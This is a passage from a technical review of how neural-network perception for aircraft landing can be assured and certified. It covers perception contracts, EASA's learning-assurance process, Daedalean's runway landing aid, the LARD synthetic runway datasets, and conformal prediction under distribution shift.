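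Most of the rejected conditions had ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, but the effect of sun angle also depended on the ambient light. With nearly normal ambient light, a sun angle of 14 to 23 degrees caused glare that hid the runway points. In dim light, between 0.4 and 0.6, the same sun angles made the estimates reliable. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle would therefore have excluded some safe conditions or admitted some unsafe ones.

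In 30 simulated approaches under the accepted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. Under rejected conditions, it left them in eight of ten. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a racing drone, varying fog and darkness. All 20 flights under accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. The method clearly separates good conditions from bad ones. But by the zero-failure rule, 30 successes show only that the failure rate under accepted conditions is below about 10%.

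The proof doesn't fill this gap, because it requires every estimate to lie within the contract, and 7.6% of the samples did not. In one of the 30 approaches, the aircraft left the calculated reachable region but stayed inside the safety boxes. Along the simulated approaches, the contract contained 98.6% of estimates, compared with 92.4% in the original sample. The network and the contract were the same, so the difference came from which states and lighting conditions the researchers sampled. Conditions with larger errors would lower the figure. Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees make sense only if the sampling distribution remains the same in deployment.

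### Relaxing the fixed distribution

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) partly loosens this assumption. It distinguishes two reasons why a distribution changes. A new controller may take the aircraft to different positions, for example nearer the edge. This does not invalidate an analysis that measures error rates separately for each position, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did. The error rates at a given position may also change, which is more serious.

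Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace each error rate with an interval. During operation, their software tracks every set of probabilities for the aircraft's position that is consistent with the intervals and the estimates so far. It blocks a steering command unless the command is sufficiently likely to be safe under every one of those sets. The method was safer than earlier methods on four simulated tasks, including TaxiNet, but the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

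The intervals account for the limited number of images but not for changes in the weather. The table of heading errors shows that the network classified 2,139 of 7,035 straight-ahead images as "left", and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 29% to 32%. If fog raised the rate to 50%, the guarantee would no longer apply, however many clear-weather images the researchers had used. Engineers could also measure the rates in fog and widen the intervals to include them, but the software would then block more commands.

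*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's path and its controller together, using a limit on the perception error that varies with the vehicle's position. On a benchmark based on a small racing car with a laser scanner, it kept the car safe in every test, while an earlier method did so in 93% of tests. Its guarantee would also no longer hold if a change in conditions pushed the errors above that limit.

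In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a perception contract in reverse while the vehicle is moving. An ordinary contract starts from the true state, which is unknown during operation, so their software starts from the network's estimate. It uses errors recorded earlier in various conditions to calculate which true states could have produced that estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were true. If the car ahead could be 15 to 25 metres away, for example, the controller uses 15 metres.

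Miao and colleagues tested this correction on simulated cars with camera-based cruise control in varied weather, including rain and fog. Of the 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe, and those drives took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to gaps in the learned sets of possible states. If the true state is missing from a set, even the riskiest state in that set may be less dangerous than the true one.

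## A neural network landing aid and the aviation certification rules

Before a neural network may guide an aircraft to a runway, its maker needs a regulator's approval, but regulators designed their approval process for software that people write line by line. In 2019, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean began studying how to adapt that process to neural networks, using a camera-based landing aid as their example. EASA published the result, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents the findings of a second project, which ended in 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean also studied the landing aid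 with the FAA and tested it in flight.

### The landing aid

Daedalean's Visual Landing System guides small private aircraft to paved runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera, so it still works if GPS fails or someone jams the signal. Balduzzi and colleagues cite accident statistics to explain why such an aid would be useful even in good weather. About 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and more than 90% of accidents happen when pilots can fly by sight. (Most private flying also takes place in such weather, so the second figure doesn't mean that good weather is dangerous.)

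During cruise, one neural network detects runways in the camera image and conventional software tracks them from frame to frame. The pilot selects a runway, or the system takes it from the flight plan. On the final descent, a second network receives only the part of the image around that runway and estimates the runway's outline. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position and attitude, smooths the results over time, and shows how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path, much as a radio landing aid does. Each output comes with an uncertainty estimate and a flag marking it as valid or invalid. Another component checks whether the images are of the kind that the performance figures apply to.

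Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses, pilot assistance and full autonomy. Their safety analysis includes fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of events can cause the system to lose guidance or give wrong guidance without warning. They also measured how long the network's errors last, because smoothing works well only on brief errors.

### Two flights in Florida

The main flight tests took place in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present. A Cessna 182 carrying the camera made two flights. The report's summary gives a total of 18 approaches, but its appendix plots 20 (11 from the first flight and nine from the second). Some were ordinary landings and others were designed to test robustness. According to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified both runways it had been trained on and runways absent from its training data.

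Conditions on the second flight were difficult, and the camera's images were darker than the view from the cockpit because it had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of five milliseconds. A requirement based on what a pilot can see would therefore also have to account for the camera's limits.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. But Daedalean's own staff wrote the report, and 18 approaches is a very small sample. By the zero-failure rule, even 18 perfect approaches could not rule out a failure rate of up to 15%. The flights show that the system can work in a real aircraft, but evidence that it works reliably has to come from how its developers built it and from much larger tests on recorded images.

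### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually picture the development of a system as a V. On the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. They write the code at the bottom and verify it level by level up the right side. A reviewer can trace code back to a requirement, but can't do the same for a neural network's parameters.

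Learning assurance extends the same discipline to data and training. EASA and Daedalean arranged its steps in a W, which has an extra peak in the middle because engineers verify the network twice:

1. They write the system's requirements and work out what the network has to achieve for the system to meet them.
2. They collect and label separate datasets for training, validation and testing, all of which must represent the conditions in the requirements.
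3. They decide how to measure performance and which network designs to try, then train the candidates and choose between them using the validation data.
4. They verify the trained network on the test data and pass its failures on to the safety assessment.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, along with its running time, its use of memory and the software around it.
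6. They check independently that the data was complete and correctly used, and finally that the whole system meets its requirements.

The second verification is necessary because the network in the aircraft differs slightly from the one the engineers trained. They may round its parameters to fewer digits or remove those that contribute little, so that it fits on a smaller computer. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold on the aircraft's computer. Even small numerical changes need checking, because a landing system turns errors of a few pixels into large errors in position.

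Cima and colleagues also correct a passage in the first report that was unclear about the test data. Engineers may use the validation data repeatedly while choosing a network, but each time, their choice fits that data a little better. The test data has to stay out of this process, or the test result will be too optimistic.

### From a navigation limit to an error threshold

The first step of the W is often the hardest, because a requirement such as "guide the aircraft safely" doesn't specify how accurate a network must be. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, gives a worked example. It derives requirements for a Runway Alignment System, which helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. The system switches on once a separate camera-based system has found the runway.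 Its own network uses no images. It receives the last 12 seconds of position, speed, height and direction, sampled five times a second, and predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. The pilot sees a suggested correction and decides whether to follow it.

Dalla Corte starts with the consequences of failure. He classes misleading guidance as a major failure condition and a loss of guidance as a minor one. He then needs a measure of how often the guidance is misleading. The average error is unsuitable because a network can have a small average error and still make a few dangerous ones, so he defines the exceedance rate:

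ExR(τ) = (number of test cases with an error larger than τ) / (number of test cases)

The threshold τ is the largest error the system can tolerate. Dalla Corte would take it from a regulation if there is one, or else from the tolerance of a comparable conventional system. If neither exists, he would use engineering judgement agreed with the regulator. Here he uses a satellite navigation standard that allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles on approach. Because the network might be wrong in latitude and longitude at once, he divides this limit by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles, or 0.0033 degrees of latitude.

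The maximum exceedance rate depends on severity. The second column of the table applies to the whole test set, and the third to the groups of conditions in which the network does worst.

| Worst result of misleading output | Limit over all test cases | Limit in the worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

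The margin ε allows for the difference between the test result and the true rate. Dalla Corte wants at most a 0.01% chance that the difference is larger than ε, and suggests calculating ε with the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

2 · exp(−2nε²) ≤ 0.0001

With 10,000 independent test cases, ε is 2.2 percentage points, so the alignment network would pass with an exceedance rate of up to 2.8%. With fewer than about 1,980 cases, ε is larger than 5 points, so even a network that made no errors would fail.

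These limits are Dalla Corte's own proposals, and he describes them as ambitious but achievable. His threshold of 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) is very loose, however, since runways are usually less than 60 metres wide. Simply extending the helicopter's present course and speed would give a 370-metre error only if the helicopter accelerated in one direction at 0.75 g for the full ten seconds. Almost any predictor would meet the requirement, so meeting it is little evidence that the network can line a helicopter up with a runway. The rule sets only an upper limit on τ, though, so a developer could choose a much smaller value.

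The 5% limit also looks strange beside aviation's target for a major failure condition, which is one in 100,000 flight hours. Dalla Corte expects monitors, fallback systems and the pilot to make up the difference, and he sketches a conversion between the two units as future work. If the system fails only after k bad outputs in a row, and each output is bad with probability p, the rate per flight hour is roughly

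(N / k) · p^k

where N is the number of outputs in an hour. At five outputs a second and a 5% exceedance rate, seven bad outputs in a row would occur about twice in a million hours, comfortably within the target. But the formula relies on successive errors being independent, which Dalla Corte acknowledges is a strong assumption. In his system, two successive inputs share 59 of their 60 samples, and one gust of wind could easily cause seven bad outputs.

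The limit for the worst conditions exists because an average can hide poor performance in them. In Dalla Corte's illustration of an image-based system, the exceedance rate is 0.3% by day in good visibility and 4.8% at night with visibility below a kilometre. Only 96 of the 7,284 test cases come from such nights, so the overall rate is 0.8%. He applies no margin for sampling error to this limit, because adding more night cases would make the test set less representative. As a result, a network with a true exceedance rate of 10% on such nights would pass the 7.5% limit about one time in four. Testing each condition on a larger dataset of its own would avoid this.

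For a camera-based system, the same chain would depend on the geometry of the image. Dalla Corte's rule for this case sets the threshold for the network's error by dividing the largest acceptable error in the system's output by the factor by which the system magnifies the network's error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landing system's computed distance may be wrong by up to 50 metres, and that an error of one pixel in a runway corner changes that distance by 100 metres. The threshold is then half a pixel. The better of the two networks that Valentin and colleagues tested had a median error of 1.9 pixels, so it would exceed this threshold on most images.

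### The generalisation guarantee

The margin ε comes from statistical learning theory, which the W-shaped process relies on to connect a network's measured error with its error in service. Balduzzi and colleagues write the guarantee as

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_in is the average error on the development data, E_out is the expected error on new data, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is smaller than ε.

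Engineers can calculate ε from the training data, but because training has already fitted the network to those images, the calculation must allow for every network that training might have produced. There are very many of these when a network has millions of parameters. Dalla Corte's literature survey concludes that nearly all such bounds apply only to narrow cases, become impractical for large networks or are far too cautious. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners on machine learning approval, warns that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on one of them would tend to choose the worse network.

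It is simpler to use test images that played no part in training. For a single network, Hoeffding's inequality gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 independent images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 1.2 percentage points. If the network is wrong on 2% of the test images, its true error rate is probably below 3.2%. If the engineers test 20 networks on the same images and keep the best one, the 95% confidence has to hold for all 20 at once, and ε rises to 1.7 percentage points.

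This precision is enough for comparing research prototypes but not for aviation. Since ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, reducing it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion images. A camera taking ten images a second would need about 4,750 years to record them.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, with enough training data, performance on new data can come as close as desired to performance in development, provided the developers draw their data independently from the distribution that the system will meet in service. For example, ten thousand images from Florida in March can be used to estimate the error rate under those conditions to within 1.2 points. The formula gives the same margin for Zurich in November, but that margin is unjustified because the images were not drawn from those conditions.

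### A bound for changed conditions

A famous result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2010 drops the assumption that the two distributions are the same. For a classifier with two possible answers, such as "runway" and "no runway", it states that

error in service ≤ error in test conditions + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the test conditions differ from those in service, using networks of the chosen design. Any two such networks disagree at some rate in each set of conditions, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of networks. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test and service error rates that a single network of this design could achieve.

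The proof compares the network under test with a reference network, the one that achieves λ. When the network under test is wrong in service, either the reference network is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in service is at most ½d higher than in the test conditions. In the test conditions, whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

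d can be large enough to make the bound very loose. Suppose that a detector errs on 1% of clear images but will process only hazy ones in service, and that networks of this design can tell hazy images from clear ones 95% of the time. Some pair of networks could then disagree on 95% of hazy images and only 5% of clear ones, which makes ½d at least 90%. The bound on the error rate in haze is therefore at least 91%. If only 5% of the images in service are hazy and the detector errs on 40% of those, its true error rate is 2.95%, but the bound is at least 5.5%, nearly twice as high.

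In effect, the bound allows for a failure on every image that networks of this design can recognise as new, whether the novelty is fog over the runway or an unfamiliar shade of grass beside it. This makes the bound unusable at aviation's error rates. A recognisable new condition in one image out of 1,000 adds up to 0.1 percentage points to the bound, which is a thousand times an error rate of one in a million.

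Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images, but an estimate accurate to within one in a million would again take an enormous sample. They cannot estimate λ without correct labels from the new conditions, and if they had those labels they could test the network on them directly. Assuming that λ is small can be a serious mistake, because under concept shift the correct answer changes while the images stay the same. This happens when a controller moves a flight to a parallel runway, in which case d is zero and only λ reflects the change.

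### Specifying the ODD at the level of data

A guarantee holds only for a particular distribution, so someone has to define it. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two methods, which developers can combine. One is to list explicit parameters, such as weather, time of day, location and the aircraft's position, and add measurements of the images, such as brightness and contrast. An input is inside the ODD if every value is within its allowed range.

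This works best when the network's inputs are a short list of numbers. Dalla Corte's ODD, for example, limits the helicopter to heights of 50 to 3,000 feet, ground speeds of 120 to 160 knots and a course within 15 degrees of the runway's direction. Simple software can check all of these during flight. Mistakes are still easy to make. The ODD allows distances of up to 10,000 metres from the runway, but it also requires the helicopter to be within 0.05 degrees of the runway's latitude and longitude, which anywhere on Earth means within about 8,000 metres. The network's inputs also omit wind, which Dalla Corte lists as a source of uncertainty and suggests adding.

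For images, the number of parameter combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Eight parameters divided into five bands each give 390,625 combinations, more than three times the number of images in LARD 2.0. Setting a separate range for each parameter also ignores interactions, such as the one Li and colleagues found between sun angle and ambient light.

Many features of an image, such as the appearance of the land around an airport, have no convenient parameter whose range can be specified. For these features, developers can derive the ODD from data. They collect many images from the intended operation and use an algorithm to summarise each one in a few numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for this, finds the directions in which the images vary most and records each image's position along them. The region that the collected images occupy then defines the ODD. The images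 need no labels, so developers can use many more of them than they can for training.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect this description to be more powerful than a list of parameters but harder to interpret. One of the derived numbers might combine haze, season and sun angle, so a pilot could not use it to decide whether to switch the system on. The derived ODD also depends on which images the developers collected. If they never flew in fog, it will exclude fog, which is safe, but it may also exclude harmless scenes that they missed. If they collected images in fog by accident, it will include fog whether or not the network performs well there.

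The sixth step of the W therefore includes a check that the developers identified the operating conditions correctly and that their data covers them. The methods for this are still immature. *MLEAP* listed more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested tools and academic methods on tables and images. None could isolate even a few of those factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. *MLEAP* recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then the trained network's errors to find what is still missing.

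*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a related gap in EASA's guidance. EASA sets objectives but gives developers little help in turning assumptions about an aircraft's operation into an ODD for the network, or in tracing the ODD to the network. Two developers could follow the same guidance for the same landing system and define different ODDs, so their error rates would not be comparable.

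### The rules in late 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA has final general rules for certifying neural networks in aircraft, though EASA is further along with a dedicated set of requirements. EASA published its first guidance in 2021, drawing on its work with Daedalean, and expanded it in a concept paper in March 2024. The paper divides AI systems into three levels: assistance to people, teaming between people and AI, and advanced automation. It covers the first two, and its examples include Daedalean's landing aid and a taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

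In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for comment. It turns the concept paper's approach into proposed specifications and guidance on AI trustworthiness for aviation in general. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this framework to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Until EASA adopts final versions, applicants have no settled list of sufficient evidence.

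Regulators usually leave much of the detail to industry standards, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the equivalent for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The committee had more than 500 members in 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues expected at the time that it would publish a process standard by the end of 2022, but the standard is still a draft.

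The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's framework. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it set out to work within its existing safety requirements, introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes systems that engineers freeze after training from those that keep learning in service, which need a different kind of assurance. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA's second level centres on teaming between people and AI. EASA's concept paper includes an ethics-based assessment and detailed objectives for explaining a system's outputs, so a developer seeking approval from both agencies may have to produce evidence for EASA that the FAA does not request in the same form.

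Whether a landing aid assists the pilot or acts autonomously matters more than the differences between the agencies. According to Dalla Corte, EASA's concept paper does not currently allow AI systems whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. This could still permit a display that a pilot can check against the view outside, but probably not a system that lands the aircraft alone. The FAA worked with Daedalean partly to inform its requirements for "non-required safety enhancing equipment", which an aircraft doesn't have to carry but which may make it safer. If a landing aid were approved in this way, the pilot would remain responsible for the landing.

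## Runway detectors trained on synthetic images

Several of the runway studies above used LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset, mostly of synthetic images, that Airbus and several French partners first released in 2023. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) describe a training set of 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,315 images, of which only 103 show real landings. The real images came from landing videos on the web, and people marked the runway corners in them by hand.

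### Labels from geometry

Google Earth Studio, an animation tool, renders each synthetic view from satellite pictures laid over a model of the terrain. To label the view, a script starts from the coordinates of the runway's four corners, which someone has to record only once. It first converts each corner's position into distances from the camera: x metres to the right, y metres down and z metres ahead. It then projects the corner onto the image:

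u = u₀ + f · x/z

v = v₀ + f · y/z

Here (u, v) is the corner's position in pixels, (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a corner 30 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight appears 20 pixels right of centre from 3 kilometres away and 40 pixels right from 1.5 kilometres.

These labels are accurate only if the rendered runway lies exactly where the coordinates put it. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues used five image sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The same coordinates fell in slightly different places in each source, and an offset of a few metres at one corner is enough to make a label useless. The researchers therefore placed a virtual camera directly above each end of every runway. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled examples found the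 striped threshold marking in each picture, and software used the marking to calculate the corners' coordinates for each source. LARD 2.0's labels depend partly on another neural network, but the detection was easy because each picture showed one marking near the centre.

### The approach cone

LARD takes its camera positions from an approach cone, the set of positions and attitudes an aircraft might plausibly have while landing. The original cone had the same distance and angle limits as the ODD of Cappi and colleagues, but Bougacha and colleagues found that it allowed unrealistic landings. An airliner may bank steeply six kilometres out but not just before touchdown, so they divided the cone into three segments with different limits.

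| Distance before the runway threshold | Largest yaw | Largest roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | 24° | 30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | 24° | 15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | 18.5° | 10° |

The generator picks ten random views in each segment for every runway.

A detector should preferably still find the runway when the aircraft drifts slightly out of the cone. Bougacha and colleagues labelled a runway as "Extended ODD" if the aircraft's position or attitude was outside the cone's limits but within twice those limits. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone found 4,632 of the 8,178 extended ones in the test images, or 57%. Training on both kinds raised this to 7,808, or 95%.

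The wider training lowered average precision (AP) from 0.70 to 0.63 when only runways inside the cone counted as correct, because the extra detections were scored as false alarms. AP, the usual measure, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of runways that the detector finds. In practice, the extra detections are helpful at an airport with a single runway, but where several runways lie close together, the detector may show the crew one that the aircraft is not approaching.

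### What the images leave out

LARD 2.0 includes only good-weather images because Google Earth and the other virtual globes can't simulate clouds, and Bougacha and colleagues wanted to compare all five image sources under the same conditions. The two flight simulators could add clouds and darkness.

Google doesn't disclose how its software blends satellite pictures and adjusts them for the time of day, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this processing could introduce biases. Rendered images also lack a real camera's faults, such as the fixed aperture and limited exposure that darkened Daedalean's images in Florida.

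A detector can learn features specific to one renderer. Bougacha and colleagues showed this by training eleven detectors of the same design on images from five synthetic sources. Five detectors learned from a single source, five from all sources but one, and one from all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. The detectors trained only on ArcGIS or only on Bing Maps did fairly well on each other's images, and both of these sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. The best single source was Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite pictures, but training on all five sources gave the best average result. None of these tests used real footage, so they show only that training on varied sources helps a detector work on other kinds of synthetic images.

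### From a simulator to a real camera

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested runway detectors directly on real images in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They trained one detector on 1,000 real images of 19 airports, from a private collection taken by an aircraft while landing in the United States. They trained another on 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, covering 199 airports. Both were Faster R-CNN models already trained to find everyday objects in photographs. The main test used 200 real daytime images from eight airports absent from every training set.

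Three more detectors learned from real and synthetic images together. The first drew training images at random from the combined collection. The second saw equal numbers of each kind at every training step. The third did the same and also used an adapted version of a method called CARE, which adds a penalty to the loss when the network represents real and synthetic runways differently inside:

total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

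Chigot and colleagues then repeated the training with 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night-time synthetic images in place of the 10,000 daytime ones, and added a test on 200 real night images. No training set included real night images.

The table gives a strict version of AP, in per cent, averaged over ten thresholds for how well the predicted box must match the true one. The thresholds run from 50% to 95% intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

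| Training images | Day test, daytime synthetic images only | Day test, half of synthetic images at night | Night test, half of synthetic images at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Random mixture | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Equal numbers with CARE | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

(The real-only detector saw no synthetic images, so its daytime score is the same in both columns.)

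By day, training on the synthetic images worked as well as training on the real ones, but the synthetic set had ten times as many images from ten times as many airports. One synthetic image therefore probably helps much less than one real image from a new airport. Randomly mixing the two kinds raised AP by 6.7 points over real images alone and by 6.2 over synthetic images alone. The more elaborate methods added little. CARE beat the random mixture by 0.7 points by day and 0.4 at night in the second experiment, but lost to it by 1.6 points in the first. The test set, 200 images from eight airports, is too small for these differences to show which method is better.

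At night, the detector trained on real daytime images lost 43 of its 59 points, and it failed to detect the runway in an example that Chigot and colleagues show. Adding synthetic night images to the training data raised the night score by about 28 points. Some of that gain may have come from the additional airports rather than the darkness, and the researchers give no night scores for detectors trained on synthetic daytime images alone, which would help separate the two effects. Even the best detector scored 24 points lower at night than by day.

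Labelling errors may account for part of the remaining gap. Software labelled the real images from GPS positions, and miscalibration or passing clouds could have made some labels wrong. A perfect detection would then count as a failure under a standard that requires a 95% match. The scores can't be converted into a rate of failed approaches, because AP combines missed runways, false alarms and slightly misplaced boxes in one number.

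### Enlarging the box

Slightly misplaced detection boxes can still be useful if the rest of the landing system accounts for how reliable they are. The next stage searches for the runway's corners only inside the box, so the box has to contain the whole runway. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on LARD's synthetic images. Their average precision on the test set was 97% and 98%, but it fell to 0.8% and 1.3% when a detection counted only if the box also contained the whole runway.

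The remedy was conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered. It turns a record of past errors into a safety margin, and it works for any frozen network. The developer runs the network on n labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For each image, the developer records how many pixels the left side of the predicted box falls short of the runway's left edge. (The number is negative if the box extends past the edge.) If α is the share of failures that the developer accepts, the margin is the error in position

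⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

when the errors run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean "round up".

Suppose there are 19 calibration images, the four largest errors are 4, 5, 7 and 15 pixels, and α is 10%. The formula gives ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 7 pixels, so the software moves the left side of every future box out by 7 pixels. If a new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 18, regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network.

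All four sides of the box must be far enough out. Zouzou and colleagues use the standard Bonferroni correction, which allows each side a quarter of α, so that the chance of at least one side failing is at most α. With α at 10%, each side may fail 2.5% of the time, and 19 images are no longer enough, because the formula requires the 20th smallest error and there are only 19. The developer would need at least 39 images.

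Zouzou and colleagues set α at 30%, so the target coverage, the share of enlarged boxes that contain the whole runway, was at least 70%. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box. Actual coverage was 73.9% to 77.1%, and they attribute the slight excess to the Bonferroni correction. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side in images resized to 640 by 640, and the boxes became 11% to 16% larger in linear size. The stricter score rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%.

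A fixed margin suits nearby runways better than distant ones. If a perfect box is 25 pixels square and the software adds 9 pixels on each side, the true box covers 34% of the new one, so the detection counts as a miss even under the lenient 50% standard. This may be why YOLOv5's ordinary score dropped from 96.9% to 92.7% with fixed margins but only to 96.2% with proportional ones.

A coverage of 77% means that nearly one box in four still cuts off part of the runway. A developer can ask for more, but with four sides, the smallest α for which the method gives any margin at all is

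α = 4 / (n + 1)

With 2,000 calibration images, the failure rate is one in 500. To reach one in a million, the developer would need about 4 million images. The margin added to the runway box would then depend on the few largest errors in that set, so the box might fill most of the picture.

The guarantee also excludes runways that the detector misses completely, because there is no box to enlarge. It applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be very poor in one condition. If 95% of images are clear and 5% are hazy, coverage of 94% in clear air and 14% in haze averages 90%.

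### Coverage after a shift

The ranking argument requires the observations to be exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as being equally likely to appear in any order. Synthetic calibration images followed by a real landing break this condition because the real image always comes last. The results for YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 hardly test this case. Real images make up about 4% of LARD's test set, so if the conformal tests had the same mix, failure on every real image would have lowered overall coverage by less than 5 percentage points.

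How much coverage a shift can cost is the subject of Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Each calibration image i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developer fixes in advance. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new image trades places with calibration image i. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every image a weight of 1, and its loss is then at most roughly the average of the dᵢ.

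If the images are independent and the error distributions of the new image and image i are a distance t apart, dᵢ is at most 2t − t². With t at 0.05 for every image, the loss is at most 9.75 points, and a 90% guarantee becomes one of about 80%. (When all calibration images come from a single distribution, the loss can't exceed t itself, or 5 points here, because changing the distribution of one image changes the probability of any event by at most t.)

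The bound depends on the detector's errors rather than on the images, which is important for synthetic data. Software can probably tell a Google Earth view from a photograph almost every time, so the distance between the two kinds of image is close to 1, and a bound based on that distance would be useless. The detector might still make similar errors on both. That similarity would not reduce the divergence bound used in learning assurance, which grows with any difference between the images that the network could recognise.

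However, a developer needs labelled real images to check whether the errors are alike, and could calibrate on those directly. The bound is more useful for deciding how to combine a few real images with many synthetic ones. Suppose a developer has 2,000 synthetic images with dᵢ = 0.3 and 100 real ones with dᵢ = 0.05 (these numbers are invented). With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 29 percentage points. Giving each synthetic image a weight of 0.01 reduces the largest possible loss to 9 points. Barber and colleagues tested the same idea on Australian electricity use data by giving recent records more weight. Coverage fell far below the 90% target for long periods with ordinary conformal prediction, but stayed close to it with the weighted version.

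### Reweighting for a known change

When a developer knows how the mix of conditions will change, a more precise correction is possible. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration error by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (how often input x occurs in service) / (how often it occurs in calibration)

and take the margin from the weighted errors. This restores the full guarantee under covariate shift, provided that the ratio is right. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% and 5,000 random divisions of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unchanged test data but only 82.2% after they altered the mix of inputs. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%.

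If 20 of a runway detector's 1,000 calibration images are hazy, but 40% of the images in service will be, each hazy error gets a weight of 20 and each clear one a weight of about 0.6. This makes the margin larger if the detector does worse in haze. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this effect for difficult inputs in general.

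The margin also becomes less certain, because 20 images now determine much of it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of images is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which here gives about 120 instead of 1,000. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected, and any one set can do worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that weighting generally makes this problem worse. In its example, one rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common, while the ratio for everything else stays near 1. A guarantee that scales with the largest ratio then treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

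Reweighting fails completely for conditions missing from the calibration set. If none of the 1,000 images is hazy, there is no measured error for haze to reweight. Reweighting rendered images also cannot show how the detector performs on photographs. A developer could reweight LARD to match an airline's mix of distances and approach angles, but would still need real footage to learn how the detector behaves with a real camera.

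### Proofs about changed pixels

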